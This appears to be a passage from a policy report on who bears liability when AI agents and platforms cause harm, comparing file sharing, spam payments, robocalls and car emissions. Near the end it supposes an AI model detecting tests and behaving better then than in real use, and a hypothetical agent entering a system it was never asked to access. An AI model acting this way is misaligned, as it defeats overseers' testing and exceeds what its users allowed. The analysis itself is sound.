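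Amazon said it only provided logistics, and federal law exempts companies that only store and move goods. According to Consumer Reports, the commission replied that Amazon had "extensive control" over the products because it also handled pricing, payments, returns and refunds. Amazon (2025) argued in its lawsuit that the commission was stretching a statute that the commission's own acting chairman had called "not perfectly clear". Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026) lists other disagreements, including whether Amazon had already done enough to warn and repay customers.

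The Consumer Product Safety Commission says a federal court in Maryland ruled in its favor on 24 November 2026 and dismissed Amazon's suit. Amazon says it is reviewing its options and has already carried out many of the remedies (Dow Jones, in Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026)).

The ruling concentrates the duty to warn and refund customers in one company that can pay. It does less for someone burned by a product, because a refund doesn't cover the hospital bill. It also concerns products that passed through Amazon's warehouses, unlike Oberdorf's collar, which The Furry Gang shipped itself.

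### When the platform's own AI writes the words

Amazon's sellers made their own products, but platforms now offer AI tools that write part of a customer's advertisement, which makes it harder to tell whether the words are the customer's or the platform's.

On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled in two cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's advertising tool had used AI to generate some of the false text and images. Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta against that claim. He dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread what the scammers wrote. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes both rulings.

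Meta also said that software had reviewed the advertisements, so no employee knew about them. Seeborg was not persuaded, writing that "It was Meta's decision to use technological review tools". A court might respond similarly if the three-person lender said that its compliance agent had missed the problem. According to Eric Goldman's blog, however, Seeborg never properly addressed what it means for a machine to know something.

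The *Bouck* investors still lost in June, when Seeborg accepted that if Meta's own false statements had led people to buy shares, the case was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the investors from bringing it under state law. The argument that got them past Section 230 had therefore helped defeat their case. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason.

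In Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google because its AI allegedly made up accusations against him, including of sexual assault. In July, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had not relied on Section 230 in its motion, and had accepted for the sake of argument that AI output can be defamatory. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer) argues that Section 230 gives no protection here. The ruling is weak evidence that Google will lose, since at this stage Delaware requires only that a claim be possible. For example, Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 people who received false statements about him came from the same AI that he says made up the accusations.

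A regional court in Munich went further on 28 May 2026, when it ordered Google to stop repeating false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. Search engines in Germany are normally liable only after someone tells them about an obvious violation. But according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they contained claims found in none of the pages they cited. The court also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves.

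The publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since the cited websites had never made the claims. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* reports that the court considered this in its decision. But the order is only temporary, and it stops the statements without compensating the publishers for lost business. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the question, because a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related case.

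Vetrugno thinks the principle covers any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. If so, it could scatter responsibility as well as concentrate it. Suppose a restaurant guide run by two people rents a model to summarise reviews, and a summary falsely says that a café poisoned its customers. The guide would be liable because the summary appears under its name. The café might then have a good claim against two people who can't pay damages. The guide could argue in its defence that Google, unlike a company that rents a model, also controlled the algorithms behind its summaries.

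### Marketplace, toolmaker or publisher

A model provider resembles a marketplace in that thousands of small businesses depend on it and it can expel them. But Amazon was liable in California largely because it handled the sale, from payment to delivery. The provider of the model behind a furniture shop's marketing agent sees the text of an email but takes no part in selling the furniture. A company that runs a store for other firms' agents, collects the payments and hosts the agents on its own computers would be much closer to Amazon's position.

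In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the courts have already changed their view once on who acts when an AI agent acts. Amazon won an injunction in March 2026 because it had refused permission, even though customers had let Perplexity's shopping assistant into their accounts, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). An appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August, holding that the person using the assistant, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. This reasoning treats the company that makes an agent like the maker of a tool.

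By this reasoning, the payroll company would count as having entered the warehouse's system, and the agent maker and model provider would not. But Perplexity's customers had asked the assistant to shop in their own accounts, whereas the payroll company's owners never asked their agent to log in to a former client's system. The appeals judges also cautioned, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

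The comparison with a toolmaker also has a weakness, because a provider has more power to prevent harm. It can monitor an agent and cut it off, whereas a company that sells hammers can't see how they are used or take them back.

For generated text, the comparison with a publisher fits better. If the furniture sellers ask only for an email that wins back customers, and the model writes "Problem with your order", the false statement comes from the provider's software. But losing Section 230 protection would not make the provider liable. Recipients would still need to identify a law the provider had broken, and anti-spam laws mainly cover the business that sends or benefits from the email.

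Courts could therefore treat the same provider differently depending on the claim. For example, they might hold it liable for a false accusation its model generated but not for a purchase its customer's agent made.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose the furniture sellers ask a shopping agent for 20 lamps at $30 each, and it orders 200. The supplier ships all 200, and the bill is $6,000 instead of $600.

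US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But a purchase counts as authorised if the cardholder gave the buyer authority to use the card, as the sellers did with the agent. Their bank could say that the agent made a bad purchase but an authorised one. Federal protection for debit cards covers only personal accounts, so it would not help the business. A consumer in the EU could usually return the lamps within 14 days, but a business has no such right. If the agent came with the same terms as the sellers' coding agent, its maker would owe them at most $240.

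The card networks have built systems to prevent some of these mistakes. Visa and Mastercard both announced agent payment schemes in April 2025. The agent gets a token instead of the card number, and the cardholder can limit what the token buys or cancel it. Mastercard requires agents to register before they can pay. In October 2025, Visa added a way for approved agents to sign their requests so shops can tell them from unknown bots. A Google protocol from September 2025 keeps signed records of what the user asked for and what was in the basket.

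A $1,000 limit on the token would have stopped the order for lamps. Without one, signed records could still show that the sellers wanted 20 lamps and the agent ordered 200, but they wouldn't necessarily settle who pays. When Visa and OpenAI announced in 2026 that they would build shopping agents together, Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, asked whether Visa would take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want and, if not, why anyone would trust the system.

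An agent maker could afford to accept this responsibility more easily than responsibility for a deleted database. Its loss is usually limited to the purchase price, which it knows beforehand. If one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and the average price is $50, full refunds would cost an average of five cents per purchase. Some customers would blame the agent for purchases they regretted, but the agent maker could use the signed records to identify many of these false claims.

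### How payment firms compensate victims and expel merchants

Some victims who pay by card can already get compensation without anyone finding the wrongdoer. In the earlier example, a fake shop took $100 from each of 300 people. Each customer can ask their own bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the bank that handles the shop's card payments. That bank then collects from the shop. If the fraudster has emptied the account, the shop's bank normally bears the $30,000 loss.

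Banks and payment firms therefore risk their own money when they accept a merchant. They check its identity, monitor complaints about it and may hold part of its takings in reserve. Their contracts usually let them suspend a merchant they consider too risky, and most online shops can't continue for long without card payments.

When a bank drops a merchant for fraud or too many chargebacks, it also adds the merchant to MATCH, a list that Mastercard runs. Other banks must check the list before accepting a new merchant, and entries stay on it for five years. The list names owners as well as companies, so banks could use it to identify someone who runs 50 shops through 50 companies, unless the companies are in other people's names. An honest business listed by mistake may be refused by every bank, and it generally has to persuade the bank that listed it to remove the entry.

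Visa's monitoring rules can miss fraud that is spread across many small merchants. Under the version introduced in 2025, Visa classes a merchant as excessive only if it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. Twenty fake shops with 100 each would all stay far below that. But Visa also measures the rate across all the merchants that a bank serves. If the 20 shops use the same bank, their 2,000 reports and disputes count together, which gives the bank a reason to look for the connection between them.

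This is the strongest example so far of a few companies providing compensation that small operators can't, but it covers only people who paid by card. The recipients of a deceptive email may have bought nothing, and the warehouse's wages went out by bank transfer.

### What platform liability costs

A platform that pays for harm but earns little from each user has a reason to remove too many of them. Suppose a marketplace earns $20 a year from a small seller and would owe $50,000 if the seller's product injured someone. Keeping the seller is profitable only if the annual chance of an injury is below

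20 ÷ 50,000 = 0.04%.

A seller with a 0.1% chance of causing harm would cost the marketplace $50 a year in expected damages, so the marketplace would drop it. If the sales are worth $200 a year to the seller and its customers, dropping the seller does more harm than good. The *Oberdorf* judges suggested that a marketplace could charge sellers more instead, which here would mean an extra $50 a year. But the marketplace would have to estimate the seller's risk, and a new two-person firm has no record on which to base an estimate.

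Legal costs can cause the same problem even when the platform would win. The appeals court that ruled for Perplexity held in a different case on 10 August 2026 that Section 230 is a defence against liability but does not stop people from suing. Platforms that lose an early Section 230 argument must now usually go through the whole case before they can appeal, and more than 3,000 lawsuits against social media companies can proceed. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, argues that many websites will remove material to avoid such costs. The Trump America AI Act, a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March, would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

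Warnings like this have not always come true. *Amazon May Be Liable for Marketplace Items* (2019), on Eric Goldman's blog, said the *Oberdorf* ruling showed that online marketplaces were endangered. The court withdrew that ruling, but *Bolger* has applied in California since 2020, and Amazon still lets other companies sell there. But small sellers have had to pay more to take part. Since 2021, Amazon has required those with more than $10,000 in monthly sales to carry $1 million in liability insurance, which also makes their victims more likely to be paid.

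Large platforms can absorb these costs more easily than small ones. If a system for verifying sellers costs $2 million a year, a marketplace with 500 million sales pays less than half a cent per sale, while one with 500,000 sales pays $4. Techdirt's *Intermediary liability stories* blames such European rules and court rulings for the lack of successful European platforms. But American companies dominated the European market long before the Digital Services Act, so their dominance is not evidence against that law in particular.

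The Act's exemption for small marketplaces reduces this disadvantage, but it means that a fraudster expelled from Amazon can move to a small marketplace that doesn't have to check its sellers. Customers there are less likely to find out who sold them the goods.

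## How earlier technologies used by many small actors were regulated

Sellers who lost one platform and moved to another were a problem long before AI agents. File-sharing programs, bulk email, internet phone calls and cars also let many people do harm. Each time, governments and victims had to choose whether to pursue the users or the companies those users depended on.

### Music file sharing

Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers for free. It kept a central index of who had which song, so record companies could stop the whole service by suing one firm, and Napster went offline in July 2001. Users moved to programs such as Kazaa, Grokster and Morpheus, which had no central index. In April 2003 a federal judge ruled that the companies behind Grokster and Morpheus were not liable for what people did with the software.

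The record companies then pursued the people sharing the songs. They sued 261 of them on 8 September 2003 and had taken action against about 35,000 by December 2008, when they ended the campaign. They usually started with only an IP address and got the subscriber's name from the internet provider through a court. Most defendants settled for a few thousand dollars. One of the first was a 12-year-old girl in New York, whose mother paid $2,000.

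File sharers had little financial reason to fear legal action. If 20 million Americans shared songs and record companies took legal action against 35,000 of them over five years, each person's chance of being targeted was 0.175%. With a typical settlement of $4,000, the expected cost was $7 per person.

The lawsuits frightened people for a while. In surveys by the Pew Internet Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, though some may have kept downloading and stopped admitting it. By February 2004 the share had risen to 18%, partly because of new paid services.

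Sweden provides better evidence, because a law that took effect there in April 2009 suddenly made it easier for copyright owners to identify file sharers. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang found that the law cut Swedish internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% in its first six months. After that the effects almost disappeared, probably because few people ended up in court.

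Suing the software companies worked better the second time. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a tool with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable when users infringe. The companies behind Grokster and Morpheus had tried to attract former Napster users, built no filters, and earned more from advertising as use of the programs grew. Grokster closed that November. LimeWire, the most popular program left, shut down its service in 2010 after losing in court. But many users had already moved to BitTorrent, a method of sharing files that any programmer could build into new software, so no single company could shut it down.

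According to the market research firm NPD, the share of American internet users who got music from file-sharing programs fell from 16% in late 2007 to 9% in late 2010. Court rulings may explain part of the fall, but legal services also gave people a reason to stop. Apple had opened the iTunes store in 2003, and Spotify reached the US in 2011. Nearly half of the people who told NPD they had cut back on file sharing in 2012 gave streaming as the main reason. A natural experiment with television also suggests that legal services reduce piracy. When NBC removed its programmes from iTunes in December 2007, piracy of them rose by about 11%, according to research by Brett Danaher and colleagues.

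Record companies also tried to hold internet providers responsible, since every file sharer needs one. According to TAGAlliances' *Muddied Harbors* (2026), music companies sent Cox Communications more than 163,000 notices about infringement by its subscribers. Over roughly two years, Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

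On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains that a provider is not liable merely for knowing that its subscribers infringe. It must have intended people to use its service for infringement, meaning it either encouraged them to or tailored the service to that purpose. Cox did neither, since internet access has substantial lawful uses, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. All nine justices agreed on the result, though two thought the majority had defined liability too narrowly.

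The ruling weakens Congress's attempt to curb copyright infringement through internet providers. Since 1998, US law has shielded providers from copyright damages if they have a policy of dropping repeat infringers. Providers now have less reason to keep such a policy, because they are unlikely to owe damages even without one.

Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* identifies possible implications of the decision for generative AI services. If the furniture sellers used an agent to distribute pirated films, the model provider could argue, as Cox did, that its product has many lawful uses. That argument would be weaker if the provider's own model had produced the copy, because Cox only carried files that other people had made. The decision concerns copyright, so it would not settle a claim over a deceptive email or a break-in.

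### Spam and the banks behind it

Sending a million emails costs so little that spam can be profitable even if hardly anyone buys. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how affiliates sent the spam for a commission, typically 40% of each sale for pharmaceuticals. The affiliate programmes that paid them ran the shops, took the payments and delivered the goods.

Early efforts to stop spam focused on the spammers and their computers. In 2009 a court ordered the spammer Sanford Wallace to pay Facebook $711 million, most of which Facebook did not expect to receive. Disconnecting the computers had a bigger effect. When two internet carriers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company, in November 2008, spam worldwide fell by more than half, but it recovered within months as spammers found other hosts.

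McCoy and other researchers then looked for something that spammers could not replace so easily. For a study published in 2011, they bought goods advertised in spam and traced which banks took the card payments. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods. A seller could replace a lost web address in minutes for a few dollars, but a seller that lost its bank could spend weeks looking for another and forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars that the old bank had held back to cover refunds.

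Visa tightened its rules on high-risk sellers in 2011, and the card networks made it easier for brand owners to complain. A software company, for example, could buy a counterfeit of its own product and ask the network to trace the payment. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the seller's bank then faced escalating fines unless it contested the complaint or prevented further sales.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether this worked by buying repeatedly from 40 affiliate programmes over two years. They also obtained records of which of the sellers' bank accounts had drawn complaints. After each account fell out of use, they checked what happened to their next purchases.

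| What happened next | Accounts without complaints (185) | Accounts with complaints (48) |
|---|---|---|
| The programme used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| It moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The complaints seem to have done little to stop sales, since purchases ended almost as often without them. The complaining company spent a few tens of dollars on a test purchase, but the complaints forced most programmes to change banks, and in many cases a programme forfeited more than $1 million as a result.

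The results also differed between the two trades. For counterfeit software, no further purchases followed 38% of the accounts with complaints, compared with 18% of those without. For pharmacies the figures were 13% and 18%, so complaints had no visible effect on whether a pharmacy kept selling. These percentages rest on only 16 software accounts and 32 pharmacy accounts with complaints, but messages between sellers are consistent with them. One participant in a Russian-language forum announced that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed.

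McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because one large manufacturer pursued every programme and each new account the programmes opened. Banks then had no reason to accept these programmes as customers. The pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable, and brand owners had pursued it less thoroughly.

Sellers adapted in several ways. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining manufacturer's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it. Some pharmacies asked new customers for photo ID to keep investigators out, which also drove away real customers. One affiliate said only about 10% of orders were going through. Other pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments with the wrong label rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. One software seller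 ran its payments through a Spanish car rental agency.

The study measured whether sellers could take payments, not how much spam people received, and it could not show how long the success would last. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* later described payment processors that served counterfeiters and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Nilson Report's *How Criminal Merchants Launder Card Payments* says the card networks' problem with fraudulent merchants has worsened in recent years. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* reports that scam shops now hide the links between their websites and the accounts that take the money, and that AI tools make such shops easier to create.

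Companies that control a chokepoint also have to be willing to act. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* found that Visa and Mastercard rarely used their power to expel scammers. A Visa executive testified that expelling scammers was not worthwhile because they could get around a ban. The software manufacturer's campaign suggests that it is worthwhile, but ordinary scam victims do not have a large company making test purchases for them month after month.

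### Robocalls

Internet calling allowed two Texas telemarketers, John Spiller and Jakob Mears, to make about a billion robocalls (automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice) in less than five months of 2019. In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, fined them $225 million.

The FCC began by fining robocallers, but it could not make them pay. Between 2015 and 2019, it issued $208.4 million in fines and collected $6,790, according to Kelley Drye's *Battle Over Collection of Robocall Fines Illustrates Broader Enforcement Issues*. The FTC did better, collecting $121 million, or about 8%, of the $1.5 billion it had won or sought since 2004, according to Fox News' *The FCC Has Fined Robocallers $208 Million. It’s Collected $6,790*.

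One obstacle is that the FCC has to ask the Justice Department to collect unpaid fines. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) lists ten cases that the agency referred between 2018 and 2024. Spiller and Mears' case reached the department in June 2023, four years after the calls. The department often cannot find the callers or has more urgent work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). The same report describes a company that agreed to a $10 million penalty in 2024 but did not have to pay because it had no money.

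The FCC says nobody collected any robocall penalties in 2024. The Congressional Research Service writes that the Justice Department recovered $9.9 million from an Idaho man that year, but this was probably a court judgment he had not yet paid.

Collecting FCC fines may now take longer. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's power to impose them, but held that people who refuse to pay must have the option of a jury trial before the government can collect, as Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains.

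Congress had already shifted much of the work to phone companies with the TRACED Act of December 2019. The Act led to rules requiring a caller's phone company to attach a digital signature to each call. The signature shows whether the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number displayed. The recipient's phone company can use the signature to decide whether to deliver the call, label it as likely spam or block it. Large phone companies had to adopt the system by June 2021.

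Only about 45% of phone calls arrive fully signed, according to the Congressional Research Service, partly because older parts of the phone network can't carry a signature. Even a valid signature shows only that the caller has the right to use the number, not that the caller is honest.

The Act also created an official system for tracing calls. An industry group asks the company that delivered a suspicious call where it came from, then asks the next company, until it reaches the source. Each company must answer within 24 hours. The warehouse would have to trace its intruder in much the same way, but it would need a court order at each step. A phone company that does not cooperate can lose its place in an FCC database, and other companies must then refuse its calls. The FCC removed about 1,400 companies in August 2025. *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations* (D'Attaray, 2026)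 reports that in October 2026 the FCC banned another provider, which had used deceptive and illegal methods.

Many illegal calls come from abroad, so gateway carriers, which bring foreign calls into the US network, have extra duties. They must check that the foreign company is in the database before they accept its calls. Mondaq's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider* reports that the FCC alleges the gateway carrier Voxbeam accepted 60,873 calls in three days from Axfone, a company that had never been in the database. Many of the calls appeared to come from the customer service or fraud departments of large American banks.

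Blocking calls has worked much faster than fining callers. In July 2022 the FCC told phone companies to stop carrying calls from a group flooding Americans with car warranty offers. The agency's chair said such calls then fell by 99%, according to Manatt's *FCC Reaches New Heights With $300M Robocall Fine*. The FCC fined the group a year later, but the fine went unpaid and the agency soon had to refer it to the Justice Department.

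A 2024 case shows the same difference between callers and phone companies. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Steve Kramer sent voters calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million and referred the case to the Justice Department that December. Lingo Telecom, which had given the calls the highest level of signature, agreed within seven months of the calls to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully.

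The overall numbers are less encouraging.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US robocalls, legal and illegal | 58.5 billion in 2019 | 52.5 billion in 2025 | −10% |
| Complaints to the FCC about false caller ID | 53,763 in 2020 | 29,180 in 2024 | −46% |
| Complaints to the FCC about automated calls and junk faxes | 38,657 in 2020 | 33,137 in 2024 | −14% |
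| Automated text messages per month | 7.3 billion in 2021 | 19.2 billion in December 2023 | +163% |

The call totals AARP reports come from the call-blocking company YouMail and include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. Yearly totals have stayed between about 50 billion and 55 billion for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall Volume Shows Little Sign of Decreasing*. In July 2026 Americans received 4.35 billion robocalls, the highest monthly total in a year, and 49% of them were telemarketing or suspected scams (ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026)).

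Signatures were designed to stop callers from faking numbers, and complaints about false caller ID fell the most, as one would expect if signatures work. But people may also have complained less because their phones blocked more calls or because they had given up. Complaints to the FTC about robocalls fell steadily from 2017 to 2024 and then rose in 2025.

Some callers adapted by sending texts, which do not carry signatures. Others switched to real phone numbers, which they could lawfully rent. In November 2026 the FCC tightened the rules for internet phone companies that want direct access to US numbers, as Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports. A bill in Congress would go further and require phone companies to post a bond before doing business, as Texas required of its oil producers.

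### Car pollution

The smog over Los Angeles in the 1950s came largely from the exhaust of millions of cars, none of which did noticeable harm alone. Drivers could not see how much carbon monoxide they were producing, and few could have redesigned an engine. Lawmakers therefore regulated the manufacturers almost from the start. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new American cars to emit about 90% less of the main exhaust pollutants by the mid-1970s. Carmakers protested and won extra time, but most 1975 models had a catalytic converter, which turns exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases.

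Regulators also controlled pollution from cars through fuel suppliers. Lead in petrol ruins catalytic converters, so from 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. It then reduced the amount of lead that refiners could add to other petrol, and leaded petrol for cars became illegal in 1996.

Car emissions rules require very little of drivers. A manufacturer must get a certificate from the EPA before selling a new model, so one set of tests covers every car of that design. The EPA can order a recall if cars on the road exceed the emissions limits.

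The results are much better than in the other three cases. According to the EPA, new cars are about 99% cleaner for common pollutants than 1970 models. Americans now drive about three times as many miles, so if every car on the road were that clean, total emissions would be about 3% of the 1970 level. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, though food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans during those years.

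Some drivers evaded the rules because leaded petrol was cheaper. EPA surveys in the early 1980s found that more than a tenth of the cars that needed unleaded had been running on leaded. Manufacturers had made the filler holes too narrow for leaded pump nozzles, but a driver could widen the hole or use a funnel. Many states now inspect cars regularly, so regulating manufacturers did not remove the need to check on users.

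A more serious failure came from a manufacturer. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. About 11 million of the company's diesel cars worldwide contained software that could detect a laboratory test and turn the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the American models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution in the US would cause about 59 early deaths.

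Regulators had missed this for years because they tested cars in a laboratory, using a routine every manufacturer knew. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. European regulators have since added road tests.

Volkswagen's size made both the harm and the remedy larger. A few people at one company put millions of dirty cars on the road, which no individual driver could have done. But once outsiders found the deception, prosecutors knew whom to charge, and the company could afford to pay. It agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the US to buy back or repair cars, compensate owners and reduce pollution. It later pleaded guilty to crimes there, and two of its employees went to prison.

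### Conditions for success

Four conditions explain much of the difference between these cases.

| | File sharing | Goods sold by spam | Robocalls | Car pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did users depend on a few suppliers? | At first, but later anyone could write the software | Yes, on three main banks | No, there are thousands of phone companies | Yes |
| Was it costly to switch? | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
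| Could the supplier see the harm? | Napster could, but internet providers relied on notices | Yes, after a test purchase | Partly, from complaints and calling patterns | Yes, by testing the cars |
| Could the target pay? | Users rarely, companies sometimes | Banks could | Callers rarely, large phone companies could | Yes |
| Result | Copying fell as legal services improved | Counterfeit software sellers mostly closed, but pharmacies adapted | Less faking of numbers, but only slightly fewer calls | New cars about 99% cleaner |

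Four cases cannot prove that these conditions decided the results, and one comparison suggests that the conditions are not enough. Counterfeit software sellers and online pharmacies depended on similar kinds of banks, but only the software sellers faced a company that pursued every new account. Enforcement also needs a person or company with a reason to keep paying for it.

A few model families power most commercial agents, so AI looks more like the spam trade than the phone network. But a phone company cannot reach anyone if other phone companies refuse to deal with it, while an operator with an open-weight model needs no model provider. That operator still has to send emails, take payments or rent a web address. The companies that connect an agent to its victims may therefore be better placed to stop a determined operator than the company that trained the model.

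Switching models can be as simple as changing a setting, which is closer to switching file-sharing programs than to finding a new bank. A provider could make switching more expensive by holding a deposit, much as the spammers' banks did. An agent maker that would forfeit $10,000 after a serious breach would have more reason to check its customers. But a two-person firm might not be able to afford the deposit, and a fraudster could choose a provider that did not ask for one.

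Another approach, suggested by file sharing, is to make the harmless option more attractive. A business that gives its agent too much access out of convenience might accept a safer product that was just as cheap and easy to use. This would not work on fraudsters, because no lawful product is a substitute for fraud.

An investigator can buy something from a suspicious shop and trace the payment, but the purchase does not reveal which model wrote the product page. Agent makers could attach a label to each customer's requests, similar to the signatures used for phone calls, and the law could require every company in the chain to answer a tracing request within a day. The warehouse could then find the payroll company without a lawsuit or luck. As with phone calls, the label would show who was responsible for an agent, but not whether its emails were true.

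Volkswagen's deception shows the risk of relying on tests that a company knows in advance. An AI model that can detect a test might behave better during it than in actual use, even if nobody at the provider intended that. The equivalent of a road test would be to examine agents doing real jobs, but unlike measuring exhaust gases, this can involve confidential information, such as a payroll agent's records.

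Large model providers could pay for a great deal of harm, as Volkswagen did for its cars' emissions, but they control much less of the outcome than a carmaker does. A carmaker designs the whole engine, and most drivers never alter it, whereas the business that uses an agent chooses its task, data and permissions. Making the provider pay for all the harm an agent causes would be like making a carmaker pay for every crash as well as for emissions.

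Congress dealt with a similar problem in phone calls by giving phone companies specific duties instead of making them liable for every fraudulent call. They must sign calls, help trace them and refuse traffic from companies that are not in the database. A phone company that breaks these rules can lose access to the network within weeks, while Spiller and Mears' case took four years to reach the Justice Department. Lawmakers could give model providers and agent makers comparable duties without first deciding who should pay for each kind of harm.

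The comparison with cars works best for unintended harm. Most drivers did not want to pollute, so a cleaner engine solved most of the problem without their help. The payroll company did not want its agent to enter the warehouse's system either, so a safer agent could help in the same way. Spammers and robocallers, however, profit from the harm itself, and for 20 years they have looked for ways around each new restriction.
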